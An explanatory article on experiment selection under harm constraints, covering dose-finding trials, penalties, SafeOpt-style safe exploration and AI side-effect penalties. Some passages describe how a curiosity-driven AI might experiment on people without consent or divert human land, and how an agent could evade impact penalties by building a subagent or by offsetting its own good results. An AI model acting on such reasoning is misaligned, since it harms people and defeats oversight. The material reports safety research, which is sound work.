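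The proof works because, whatever the agent has seen, it can never rule out an environment in which trying something once more brings maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying every course of action it can compute. Suppose one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.004%. The agent survives only if it loses the opportunity to keep trying. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself must have lost many ordinary abilities.

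The same reasoning applies to any event, including harm to other people. Either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about.

The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues add that the same result holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. Two of these agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by maximising expected information gain. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, the theorem gives the slightly weaker result that destruction either happens or stops being regularly available.

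An agent without this guarantee can stop exploring. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try another action, which gives a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The date may never come. Trying this action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward, which gives later rewards less weight, from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, trying again is worth at most 0.46, so it should take the certain 0.5.

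In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't have to try everything. Cohen replied that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still choose between giving up some knowledge and risking destruction. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a selector with forty approved assays, but any agent that explores without a fixed list can face the choice Cohen describes.

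Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. The higher the expected information gain, the more likely Mentee is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. This approach is safe only if the mentor avoids the dangerous actions.

### Whether a curious AI would spare humanity

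When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would be good for humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

Some of the research on knowledge-seeking agents supports this. Ring and Orseau expect their agent to focus on the more complex parts of its environment, and few things are as complex as human society. A planner would also avoid destroying a source of data that it couldn't replace. Human extinction would be permanent, and an AI that can't yet predict what it will study later could lose a great deal from it.

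However, a source of data can become less valuable over time. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount of information to gain. In the dial model at strength 1, the first reading gives 0.5 bits and the hundredth gives 0.007. People change and create new things, which would slow this decline, but the AI would also compare people with everything else it could study. Human cities and farms use land and energy that could power telescopes or particle accelerators. An objective that counts only information would favour those uses whenever they were expected to yield more.

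Studying humanity might not require many people. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points, whether the population is one million or eight billion.

Even if the AI kept everyone alive, it might not treat them well. Information scores tend to be higher for experiments with unpredictable outcomes, and many people's daily routines are fairly predictable. The AI could learn more about people by giving them an untested drug or causing a sudden food shortage, and the score would be the same whether or not they had agreed to take part.

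## Limiting or pricing the consequences

An experimenter who uses an information score has to bring in the consequences separately, and there are four common ways to do it.

| Approach | What someone has to supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the design region | Safe limits for the settings | Settings that are safe one at a time are unsafe together |
| Limit the outcomes | A model that predicts the outcomes | The model is worst at the start |
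| Put a price on harm | An exchange rate between harm and information | The selector switches to a harm that has no price |
| Score data and consequences together | A value for every result and every later decision | Nobody can write down or compute the whole score |

### Shrinking the region

Tightening the limits on the settings is the easiest approach, and the resulting loss of information is easy to calculate. Statisticians compare two designs by their *D-efficiency*, which is the ratio of the determinants of their information matrices per run, raised to the power 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. For a straight line fitted with half the runs at −1 and half at 1, moving the runs to ±0.7 reduces the determinant from 1 to 0.49. A line has two parameters, so the D-efficiency is the square root of 0.49, or 70%. Estimating the intercept and slope together with the same overall precision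 therefore takes 1/0.7 times as many runs, or 43% more than at ±1. An experimenter who cares only about the slope needs about twice as many runs as at ±1.

When a limit rules out the most extreme experiments, the selector usually chooses one at the limit. Sverdlov, Ryeznik and Wong (2025), in *LORDs*, calculated designs for early drug trials in which no patient may receive more than the *maximum tolerated dose*, defined as the dose that causes a toxic reaction in 20% of patients. In one scenario, the doses under study ran from 0.3 to 320 mg and the maximum tolerated dose was 80 mg. The D-optimal design under this limit gave 36% of patients exactly 80 mg.

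Sverdlov and colleagues then added a lower limit of 2.5 mg, to spare patients a dose too weak to help them. The share of patients at 80 mg rose to 47%, because an informative design needs doses that are spread apart and the weakest ones were no longer available. The D-efficiency fell to 74%, so the trial would need about 35% more patients for the same precision.

In another scenario, the top dose of 320 mg was toxic to 0.4% of patients. Adding a dose of about 1,000 mg, which was toxic to 23%, raised the D-efficiency 5.4 times. A trial of 100 patients on the wider range is therefore as precise as a trial of about 540 on the original one. But under the assumed model, the 100-patient trial causes about seven toxic reactions, compared with about one in the larger trial.

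These limits come from a guess about how toxicity rises with dose. If patients in the first scenario are really twice as sensitive as assumed, 80 mg is toxic to a third of them, and the design still gives that dose to more patients than need it for their own treatment. Methods for finding a safe limit during the experiment are a separate topic.

### Limits that are safe only one at a time

Suppose an engineer varies ten settings one at a time, keeping the others at their usual value of 0, and finds that each is safe from −1 to 1. Every test was within 1 unit of the usual state. If the engineer enters these ten ranges as the design region, the region is a ten-dimensional cube, and a D-optimal design for a linear model uses its corners. Each corner is about 3.2 units (√10) from the usual state, farther than anything the engineer has tested.

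If harm depends on this distance, the engineer can add a joint limit that keeps every run within 1 unit of the usual state. But the best design under the joint limit estimates each slope with ten times the variance, so it needs ten times as many runs for the same precision.

Limiting side effects can sacrifice much less information if some changes cancel others. Suppose each of ten settings raises or lowers the temperature of a vessel by up to 5 °C. With all ten high, the vessel is 50 °C hotter than usual. If the engineer uses only the corners with exactly four or six high settings, and spreads the runs evenly over them, the temperature never changes by more than 10 °C. This design still has a D-efficiency of 97%. However, a selector won't search for such a design unless someone who knows that all ten settings heat the same vessel adds a limit on their combined effect.

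Combinations of drugs raise the same problem, because a dose that patients tolerate on its own may be dangerous alongside another drug. In *Optimal designs for efficacy-toxicity response in dose finding studies*, Duarte and Atkinson (2025) calculated designs for single and combined drugs, with and without limits on safety, budget and the probabilities of the outcomes.

### Limiting what happens to the system

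A limit on the input doesn't always limit the result, as with the trolley that reached 10 metres per second under a force of one newton. Hu and colleagues' method limits the system's state directly. At each step, their program predicts the effects of the next few inputs. It then picks the inputs that maximise the expected improvement in the estimates minus a penalty for any predicted state outside the permitted range.

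Hu and colleagues first tested their program on a simulated pendulum with two unknown constants, which the program had to estimate while keeping the pendulum within 45° of vertical. They compared it with two random two-level signals. The first, at full strength, was informative but swung the pendulum far outside the range. The second, which they tuned as well as they could to respect the limit, gave errors too large to fit on their graph. The program soon brought the pendulum inside the range, and over 100 simulated runs its estimates were more accurate than those from the full-strength signal.

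The pendulum test had no version of the program without the limit, so it doesn't show how much information the program loses with the limit. Hu and colleagues made that comparison in their second test, on two connected water tanks with three unknown valve constants. The program let the tanks overflow without the limit but not with it, and after about 20 readings the limited version's estimates were only slightly less accurate. The program also kept emptying the first tank, which the limits didn't rule out. In a real plant, that might damage a pump.

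The program can still break the limit. Hu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 400, which in the pendulum test makes an overshoot of about 7% of the permitted range, or 6°, count as heavily against an input as learning nothing. The program may choose an input with a smaller overshoot if it would provide enough information. With a weight of 20,000, an overshoot of 1% would count as heavily. The program also needs some data before it can predict anything, so the first seven inputs in the pendulum test were random.

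### Limiting harm across a whole experiment

An experimenter can also limit the expected total of some outcome. *Optimal Exact Designs of Multiresponse Experiments under Linear and Sparsity Constraints* (Filová, Somogyi and Harman, 2025) gives the example of an invented trial with 100 patients and doses from 0 to 100. A treatment fails if it is ineffective or toxic. The D-optimal design without a limit had 49 expected failures. Reducing this to 40 kept 98% of the D-efficiency. Filová and colleagues then added a budget 30% below the original cost, a minimum number of different doses, a minimum gap between doses and limits on the number of patients at each dose. The final design had 37 expected failures and a D-efficiency of 89%.

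A limit on the total number of expected failures doesn't protect each patient. The design with 40 expected failures still gives 19 patients a dose of 89, which under the trial's assumed model is toxic to about 77% of the people who take it. The limit also counts a toxic reaction and an ineffective treatment equally. An experimenter who thinks one is worse than the other can set separate limits for the two, or add a maximum dose.

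### Plant-friendly tests

Refineries and petrochemical plants depend heavily on models that engineers fit to data from running processes, where a large disturbance can spoil the product. Engineers call a test *plant-friendly* if it stays within the operator's limits on its length, the size of the inputs and outputs, or how fast the inputs change.

*Plant Friendly Input Design for Parameter Estimation in an Inertial System* (2014) describes an index of friendliness:

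friendliness = 1 − n/(N − 1)

N is the number of steps in the signal, and n is the number of times it switches level. Friendliness ranges from 1 for a constant signal to 0 for one that switches at every step. The most informative two-level signals can therefore have low friendliness.

In the paper's simulation, which uses a continuous version of the index, the most informative input jumped abruptly between levels. When the designer accepted 75% of the best D-efficiency, the input became almost constant. This result may be unusually favourable, because the simulated system began far from its resting level, and its return to that level gave information without any switching of the input. The index also ignores the size of a constant input, so an input held at full strength for hours still has a friendliness of 1, even if it overheats the equipment.

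### Asking for enough information

Most methods of optimal design fix limits on the experiment and then maximise the information it yields. In *Least costly identification experiment for control*, Bombois, Scorletti and colleagues (2006) instead fixed the accuracy that the engineer needs and looked for the experiment that disturbs the process least. Rojas, Aguero and colleagues (2008) called this approach a new paradigm.

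An engineer whose process runs under an unsatisfactory controller needs a model to design a better one. The model only has to be accurate enough for the new controller to meet its specification. To get the data, the engineer can add a test signal to the process, which makes the product vary more than usual. The engineer wants to limit the power of this extra variation, the length of the experiment, or a combination of the two. If limiting the variation matters more, the engineer should run the experiment for as long as possible with the weakest signal that suffices. If time matters more, the engineer should use the strongest signal the equipment allows and stop as soon as the data are good enough.

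Bombois and colleagues also show that the engineer may not need a test signal. A running process varies because of random disturbances and the controller's reactions to them, and the engineer can learn from this variation. Suppose the dial experiment needs a total Fisher information of 100, as much as one reading at strength 10. Ordinary operation varies the dial with an average square of 0.25, and the engineer can add an independent push. After N readings, the information is N times the sum of 0.25 and the push's average square.

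| Readings | Average square of the added push | Total added disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.75 | 94 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 |

Bombois and colleagues call the version without a test signal "costless". It works only if the existing controller is complex enough. If the controller is very simple, the engineer may be unable to separate the effect of the input from that of random disturbances, however long the recording. The process also has to keep running under the unsatisfactory controller while the engineer waits for the data.

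The required accuracy may depend on the quantity being estimated. Wang and colleagues needed to know a truck's mass to within a given percentage. A truck with half the mass needs four times the sum of squared accelerations to reach the same percentage error. If the planner assumes that the truck is heavier than it is, the drive ends too early. Wang and colleagues suggest updating the plan during the drive as the estimate improves.

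### Putting a price on harm

Suppose the dial experiment does harm in proportion to x², and someone decides that each unit of x² costs as much as c units of information are worth. The selector then maximises

½ ln(1 + x²) − cx²

The natural logarithm gives information in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Setting the slope to zero gives 1 + x² = 1/(2c), so the best setting is

x = √(1/(2c) − 1)

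At c = 0.05, the best setting is 3. At c = 0.005 it is 9.95, and at c = 0.5 or more it is 0, so the experiment isn't worth running. The penalty makes a moderate experiment best even though information keeps rising with x.

The selector chooses well only if the price on harm is right. If the right price is 0.05 and someone enters 0.005, the selector picks an experiment that yields twice the information (2.30 nats instead of 1.15) but does eleven times the harm. If the dial stops at 10, the selector chooses 10 at any price below about 0.00495, just as it would if the price were zero.

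*cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for optimal design, points out that a price on cost and a cap on total cost are two forms of the same problem. In the dial example, a price of 0.05 and a cap of 9 on x² both lead to x = 3, but they can lead to different choices when conditions change. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 9, the selector with a cap still uses strength 3, while the selector with a price reduces the strength to 1 because each unit of harm now yields less information. A cap is therefore better when the harm must stay below a known level, and a price is better when the harm is acceptable only if the experimenter learns enough from it.

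The units of the costs matter too. Converting them from euros to cents without changing the weight makes every cost count a hundred times as much.

### Harms that have no price

A price on one kind of harm can make another kind worse. Suppose a machine has ten units of power to divide between two dials, x and w, and the reading is

y = θ(x + 0.9w) + noise

Without a penalty, the selector gives all ten units to x, because x adds more signal, and leaves w at 0. If someone notices that x is harmful and adds a penalty of 0.05x², the selector gives 0.11 units to x and 9.89 to w, which is almost w's maximum. The information falls only from 2.31 to 2.20 nats.

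The price has worked well if w is harmless, but if w heats the river, the price has caused a new side effect, even though the recorded harm from x has almost disappeared. After adding a price, a reviewer should therefore compare each setting's new value with its old one and check what each increase does outside the experiment.

### Prices in dose-finding trials

Some of the most developed work on penalizing harm concerns dose-finding trials, which have to balance the interests of participants against those of future patients. In *Adaptive Model-Based Approach for Designing Dose-Finding Studies*, Dragalin, Fedorov and Wu call these individual and collective ethics, and report that designs with a penalty reach a reasonable balance between them.

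*Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) gives a common form of the penalty for treating one patient at dose x:

penalty(x) = 1 / (E^a × (1 − T)^b)

The design maximises information per unit of average penalty. The penalty for a dose is 1/(E^a(1 − T)^b), where E is the probability that the dose is effective, T is the probability that it is toxic, and the constants a and b set how much each matters. Suppose a weaker dose works in 50% of patients and is toxic to 20%, while a stronger dose works in 80% and is toxic to 60%. If a and b are both 1, the penalties are 2.5 and 3.1, so the stronger dose must be about 25% more informative to match the weaker one. If b is raised to 2 and a stays at 1, it must be 2.5 times as informative. If both constants are 0, every dose has the same penalty and the design simply maximises information.

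In *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding*, Pronzato (2010) showed that, for suitable penalty functions, putting more weight on the penalty concentrates the chosen doses around those with the smallest penalty. An experimenter can therefore adjust the weight to balance learning against caution.

*Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies* (Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues, 2011) examines several approaches, including a "best intention" design that gives each patient the dose that currently looks best. The paper first considers a straight-line response to doses between −1 and 1, where the aim is to find the dose that produces a given response. A D-optimal design without a penalty alternates between the lowest and highest doses, while a best-intention design with limits on the estimated slope gives patients doses closer and closer to the target dose.

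In large trials, the D-optimal and best-intention designs locate the target dose equally precisely, but they can put patients at very different distances from it. If the target is at 0 and the slope equals the standard deviation of the noise, the squared distances from the target over 400 patients add up to 400 under the D-optimal design and, by the large-sample formula, to about 6 under the best-intention design. The extreme doses in the D-optimal design allow a much more precise estimate of the slope, but this matters only if someone needs to know the response at other doses.

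Giving each new patient the dose that currently looks best can also fail badly. In a second problem, the aim was to find the dose at which the response peaked. Fedorov and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials. Each trial gave three patients fixed doses, then used this rule for one patient at a time. After 400 patients, 10.9% of the trials were stuck at the highest or lowest dose, although the true peak was in the middle. None of the trials with a penalised D-optimal design got stuck. If every new patient receives the same dose, the trial collects almost no evidence that another dose would be better.

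The penalised design also had a lower average total penalty, 7.2 compared with 71.1. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because the penalty formula includes 0.1 for each patient, which alone should add 40 to the total. The comparison still shows that a selector can harm patients when it gives information too little weight, as well as when it gives it too much.

Alam and colleagues reported in 2019 that one of these penalties, Dragalin and Fedorov's, didn't improve patients' treatment as much as they had expected, so they combined it with other aims.

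### Valuing data by the decisions it improves

Prices and penalties leave open how much a nat of information is worth. Decision theory answers this by asking what the experimenter will do with the result. Kathryn Chaloner and Isabella Verdinelli set out the method in *Bayesian Experimental Design: A Review* (1995), following Lindley's work of 1972. For each result that the experiment could produce, the experimenter finds the best decision to make afterwards. The score of the experiment is the average value of these decisions, with the consequences of running the experiment included:

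score of x = average over y of [ max over d of the average of u(d, θ, x, y) ]

Here d is the later decision and u is its value, given the truth θ, the design x and the reading y. The inner average is over the values of θ that remain plausible after the reading. If every possible reading leads to the same decision, the data have no value, however many bits they contain.

Suppose an engineer will use the estimate of θ to build a machine, and an error in the estimate costs K times its square. The experiment itself costs x² in the same currency. The posterior variance of θ is 1/(1 + x²), so the expected total cost is

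K/(1 + x²) + x²

The total cost is lowest when 1 + x² = √K. With K = 100, the best setting is x = 3, for a total cost of 19. The most informative setting, x = 10, would have a total cost of about 101, slightly worse than the 100 for no experiment at all. With K = 10,000, an error costs much more, and the best setting rises to 9.95.

The full score needs a number for everything that matters, including the value of a better treatment to people outside the trial. Anything the experimenter forgets to include still has no effect on the score.

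### Learning while operating

The operator of a plant often has to run it and learn about it with the same inputs, without a separate experiment. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this *dual control* around 1960, because each input both directs the system and investigates it. Hu and colleagues credit him with the first treatment of the conflict between these two aims.

Suppose an operator wants the dial system's average output, θx, to be 1, and each period's loss is the squared distance from 1. The prior for θ has mean 0 and variance 1, so moving the dial from 0 is as likely to shift the output the wrong way as the right way. An operator who considers only the current period leaves the dial at 0, for a loss of 1. The operator then learns nothing, so the dial stays at 0 in the next period too, and this can continue forever.

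Now suppose the operator will run the system for ten more periods, using only the information from the first reading. A first push of about 1.25 raises the expected loss in that period from 1 to 2.6. But it lowers the expected loss in each later period from 1 to about 0.58, and the total over all eleven periods from 11 to 8.4. A much stronger push, of strength 3, would give more information but bring the total to 13.3.

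An exact solution has to account for how every input changes what the operator will know, how that changes the next input, and so on. With ten possible inputs and ten possible readings in each period, there are ten billion possible sequences over five periods. Engineers therefore usually use approximations, such as planning only a few steps ahead and then replanning.

### Fisheries

Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn applied this reasoning to fisheries in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (1976). Managers have to decide how many fish to leave to spawn. If they leave about the same number every year, they never find out whether a larger spawning stock would produce more fish.

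Suppose the managers of a salmon run always leave one million fish to spawn. The next generation has three million, so the fleet catches two million. The managers think that if they left two million, the next generation would be equally likely to have five million or, if the river can't support more fish, still three million. Leaving the extra million reduces the catch by one million once. If the river can support more fish, the catch then rises to three million in every later generation. If it can't, the managers return to the old policy and the catch goes back to two million. Over ten later generations, the test has an expected net gain of four million fish, but managers who consider only this year's catch will never run it.

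In this example, the informative experiment is gentler on the fish than ordinary practice, and its side effect is a year of lost income for the fishing fleet. The example assumes that one generation is enough to answer the question. Salmon numbers vary so much for other reasons that a real test might take many generations.

Getting people to accept that kind of loss has proved hard. *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) reviewed 25 attempts to plan such programmes for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large experiments, and Walters considered only two of those well designed. He blamed, among other things, the cost and risk of large experiments and the reluctance of people inside the agencies to support them.

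### Penalties for unforeseen side effects

All of these methods need someone to name the harm in advance. AI researchers have looked for a general penalty that would discourage side effects nobody listed.

In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent if its actions make states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Suppose a small laboratory has four possible states, because a vial is either intact or broken and the bench is either tidy or cluttered. An agent that does nothing can still reach all four states. After breaking the vial it can reach only two, so it receives a penalty of one half. Cluttering the bench adds almost no penalty, because the agent can tidy it again.

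*Attainable utility preservation* is similar but uses goals instead of states. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, 2020) describes an agent with a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. The agent receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it could achieve those goals, compared with doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, the agent behaved cautiously even with randomly generated extra goals. The penalty applies to increases as well as decreases, so it also discourages the agent from gaining power.

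Both penalties could miss harms that matter in an experiment. If a drug makes a volunteer sick for a day and they then recover, every later state is still reachable, so the reachability penalty is small. A change can also be both permanent and welcome, as when a treatment cures a disease.

If a penalty compares the present with what would have happened had the agent never acted, it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good results. Suppose an agent tests a treatment on a patient who would otherwise have stayed ill, and the patient recovers. The recovery counts as a side effect, so the agent can reduce its penalty by making the patient ill again once it has the data. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. They avoid the incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than from the beginning. The agent then has to predict delayed effects when it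 acts, because damage already on its way becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons. If it predicted only a day ahead, the agent would not be penalized for a drug that harms the liver a week later.

Stuart Armstrong described another way around such penalties in *Subagents and Impact Measures* (2020). Both penalties measure what the agent itself could do, so the agent could build a second agent to carry out its plans and keep its own measured abilities the same. The second agent could then change the world a great deal while the first incurred almost no penalty.

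## Finding the safe range when it is not known in advance

A limit on harm, or a penalty for it, only works if someone knows beforehand where the harm begins. Often nobody knows this for a new engine or drug. The experimenter can instead use *safe active learning*, which starts from a few settings known to be safe and finds the limit during the experiment.

Each run has to produce a *safety measure*, a reading that shows how close the run came to harm, such as how far an engine stayed below its temperature limit. The procedure is a loop:

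1. Run a few settings that an expert knows to be safe, and record both the response and the safety measure.
2. Fit one model to the response and another to the safety measure. Both are usually Gaussian processes.
3. Certify every setting whose pessimistic safety estimate is acceptable. This estimate is the predicted margin minus some multiple of its standard deviation.
4. Run the certified setting with the highest expected information gain about the response.
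5. Add the results to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose a dial runs upward from 0, and the safety measure is the margin below a temperature limit, in tens of degrees. The model uses the kernel exp(−r²/2) and a noise variance of 0.01. Before any data, the margin at each setting has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so each is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A run at setting 0 gives a margin of 1. If the pessimistic estimate is two standard deviations below the prediction, the program certifies the settings from 0 to 0.46.

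If the response has the same kernel, the most uncertain certified setting is the one farthest from the first run, so the selector chooses 0.46. If the margin there is 0.8, the certified range extends to 0.86, and the selector chooses 0.86 next.

Both times, the selector still chooses the most extreme setting allowed, which is now the edge of the certified range instead of the end of the dial. The edge is also the riskiest part of that range, and under the model the true margin there has a 2.3% chance of being negative.

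### SafeOpt and the edge of the certified set

Two papers from 2015 established the approach. Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues wrote one of them, *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, with engines and gas turbines in mind. They used one Gaussian process to separate safe regions from unsafe ones and an entropy score to choose informative runs. They also derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on balancing an inverted pendulum.

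Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting while keeping the result of every run above a threshold h. It assumes that the result never changes faster than some known rate L. If ℓ(x) is the pessimistic estimate at a certified setting x, SafeOpt also certifies a setting x′ when

ℓ(x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

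SafeOpt is designed to test settings at the edge of the known safe range. It keeps one list of *expanders*, which are settings already certified as safe where a good enough result could certify new settings, and another list of settings that might be the best. It then runs the setting with the widest confidence interval on either list.

Some of this exploration near the safety limit is unnecessary. Turchetta et al. point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that earlier methods learn about the safety of every decision, including those that don't matter for the task. Their add-on takes suggestions from an ordinary selector and explores near the limit only when the task requires it.

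Bånkestad and colleagues note that the inflated uncertainty near the edge of the design region widens the confidence bands there, which makes settings near the edge harder to certify as safe. In the earlier example with readings at 1 and 3, an end setting would need a predicted margin of 1.59 to pass a two-standard-deviation check, compared with 1.20 for the middle.

SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe gap. If a machine resonates dangerously at medium speeds but runs well at high ones, a search that starts at low speeds never reaches the high ones. *GoSafe* (2021) extends the search beyond the initial safe area by learning where a backup controller could still rescue a robot. An engine changing between two speeds certified as safe also has to pass through the speeds between them. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes* therefore covers experiments that move continuously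 through the design region, and reduces the computation needed to estimate high safety probabilities.

### What safety costs in information

*Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on simulated problems to propose safe, informative runs without refitting a Gaussian process each time. One test used about 800 recorded measurements from an engine. The network's task was to choose the speed, load and air–fuel ratio to learn how roughly the engine ran, while keeping the exhaust temperature below a limit that about half of the settings exceeded. It started with five measurements and chose 60 more, with a 5% risk tolerance for each choice.

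More than 95% of the choices were safe. The resulting model was about as accurate as one from a conventional safe selector, and more accurate than one from random choices among the settings that passed a safety check. Li and colleagues also found that when the tolerance is close to zero, safety dominates the network's training and the network stops exploring.

Measuring what is lost by staying safe requires a comparison with an unrestricted selector. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, made this comparison using three existing datasets, on robot-arm movement, airfoils and healthcare use. The selector picked records to learn from, favouring those with uncertain predictions. They added an artificial rule that unusual records were likely to break. An unrestricted selector tends to choose those records because their predictions are the most uncertain.

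Their method starts from a way of choosing records that is known to be safe enough. It then limits how much more often the new selector may choose any record than the safe one would. It uses past data to find the loosest limit that keeps the estimated violation rate within the target, which was 20% in this test.

The violation rate stayed at the target, and the prediction error fell as the selector gathered data. In some cases, the error was lower than with the unrestricted selector. Prinster and colleagues suggest that avoiding the forbidden records made learning more efficient. BALD similarly learned less efficiently because it chose remote inputs.

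Safety can require many more interventions when the experimenter has to map the whole safe region. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) assigns a cost to each intervention in a mobile network and requires the estimated safe region to lie inside the true one with a chosen probability. Meeting that requirement may take infinitely many interventions, so the method has to approximate.

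### How risk accumulates

A tolerance that keeps the risk of each run low can still allow a high risk over a long experiment. An independent 1% risk per run becomes a 63% chance of harm over 100 runs, as with the agent that kept trying a dangerous action. At the 5% tolerance of the engine test, 60 runs would include three unsafe ones on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

The experimenter can instead choose an acceptable risk for the whole experiment and divide it by the number of runs. A total of 1% over 100 runs allows 0.01% per run. This works even if the risks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one harmful run can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. The stricter limit slows the experiment down. In the dial example, the first certified range would reach only 0.24 with a 0.01% tolerance, compared with 0.40 with a 1% tolerance.

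SafeOpt's theorem already covers all the runs together. If its assumptions hold and the user accepts a 1% failure probability, there is at least a 99% chance that every run in the search is safe. But if a hundred laboratories each carried out one such search, and each really had an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would again be 63%.

Other recent methods control only the average rate of violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule that makes certification stricter when violations are too frequent. With a target of 5%, each violation raises a running score by 0.95 and each safe run lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 safe runs to offset one violation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) similarly bounds the long-run share of violations without ruling out any particular one.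 Such rules suit frequent, minor mistakes, such as failed assays, but not experiments in which a single violation could kill someone.

### Testing the guarantee

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on how many standard deviations the program subtracts from each prediction. The 2015 paper sets this number to the square root of

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the round, δ is the accepted failure probability, B is a bound on how rough the unknown function can be, and γ is the most information that t readings could give. In round 10, with δ at 1% and γ at only one nat, the formula requires more than 300 standard deviations. No new setting in the dial example could ever be certified under that rule.

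Most users therefore use a constant instead. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists many applications that use 2 or 3 and notes that this often invalidates the guarantee, although the resulting behaviour may still be cautious enough to be useful.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested the consequences on an artificial function whose roughness was known to be 10. It ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with the constant 2, then repeated the runs with a newer, less conservative formula and a failure probability of 1%.

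| Confidence bounds | Searches with at least one unsafe run, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, roughness wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Newer formula, correct roughness of 10 | 0 |

The guarantee holds when the inputs are right, but users have no reliable way to ensure that. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can't currently derive the roughness bound from what they know about a machine. They conclude that SafeOpt and similar algorithms can't be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on this bound. Setting the bound very high as a precaution can leave the search stuck at its starting point.

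Their alternative, LoSBO, certifies settings as safe using only a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, which engineers are more likely to know. Suppose an engine must not exceed 100 °C, its temperature rises by at most 4 °C per unit of the dial, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C. If the thermometer reads 80 °C at setting 5, the true temperature is at most 81 °C. That leaves at least 19 °C of margin, so the dial can go up another 4.75 units, to 9.75, without exceeding the limit.

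If the temperature really rises by 2 °C per unit, it reaches the limit at a setting of 15. If the thermometer readings happen to be exact, a selector that always runs the highest certified setting goes to 9.75, then 12.1, 13.3 and 13.9. Each run halves the remaining distance to 14.5, which the selector cannot pass because of the allowance for thermometer error.

Now suppose the coolant starts to boil at 12.5, and above that point the temperature rises by 20 °C per unit. The readings up to 12.1 are the same as before, so the program still certifies 13.3 as safe, and the engine reaches 111 °C on the next run. The earlier data could not have revealed the change, so safety depends entirely on whether the assumed maximum slope is at least 20 °C per unit.

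*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a maximum slope is about as hard to estimate as roughness. It proposes estimating the roughness from data instead, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* suggests that practitioners estimate the slope with a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, but neither method will reveal that the coolant can boil if the simulation leaves boiling out.

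The noise can also violate the assumptions. In simulations from *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), classic methods made unsafe choices when the noise varied between settings and occasionally caused very large measurement errors. A method designed for such noise stayed safe by exploring more cautiously.

A setting certified as safe can also become unsafe later, for example as the machine wears. The experimenter can model the change over time or discard old readings, and should repeat some of the gentle runs to check whether the machine still behaves the same way.

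### Harm that the safety measure misses

All these methods can show that a setting is safe only from the harms that someone measures. A thermometer on an engine doesn't measure harm to the river that receives the engine's waste heat. The experimenter can monitor the river too, and certify only the settings that pass both checks. If each check allows a 1% risk, the combined risk can be as high as 2%.

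Delayed harm is worse than missing data, because the program counts a dose as safe until the harm appears. Suppose a drug damages the liver six weeks after a dose, and the program raises the dose every two weeks. By the time the first dose shows its effect, patients have received three higher doses, each approved partly because the earlier ones looked harmless.

The simplest protection is to wait, before each increase, as long as the harm could take to appear. Raising the dose four times then takes 24 weeks instead of eight. If that is too slow, the experimenter can use an early sign, such as a liver enzyme that rises within days, as the safety measure. That works only if the enzyme reliably predicts the damage.

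Early-phase drug trials have long used rules that need no model of how the response depends on dose. In the traditional "3 + 3" design, three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a severe toxic reaction, the next three receive a higher dose. If one of the three does, three more receive the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of them reacts. Two or more reactions at a dose stop the increases.

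If a dose is toxic to 10% of patients, this rule moves to a higher dose 91% of the time. The figure is 49% if the dose is toxic to 30%, and 17% if it is toxic to 50%. The rule is far from guaranteeing safety, but it starts at a low dose, limits each increase to the next planned dose and sets the stopping criteria in advance. An automatic experiment selector can follow the same three restrictions, regardless of which experiment has the highest information score.

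### Harm that cannot be undone

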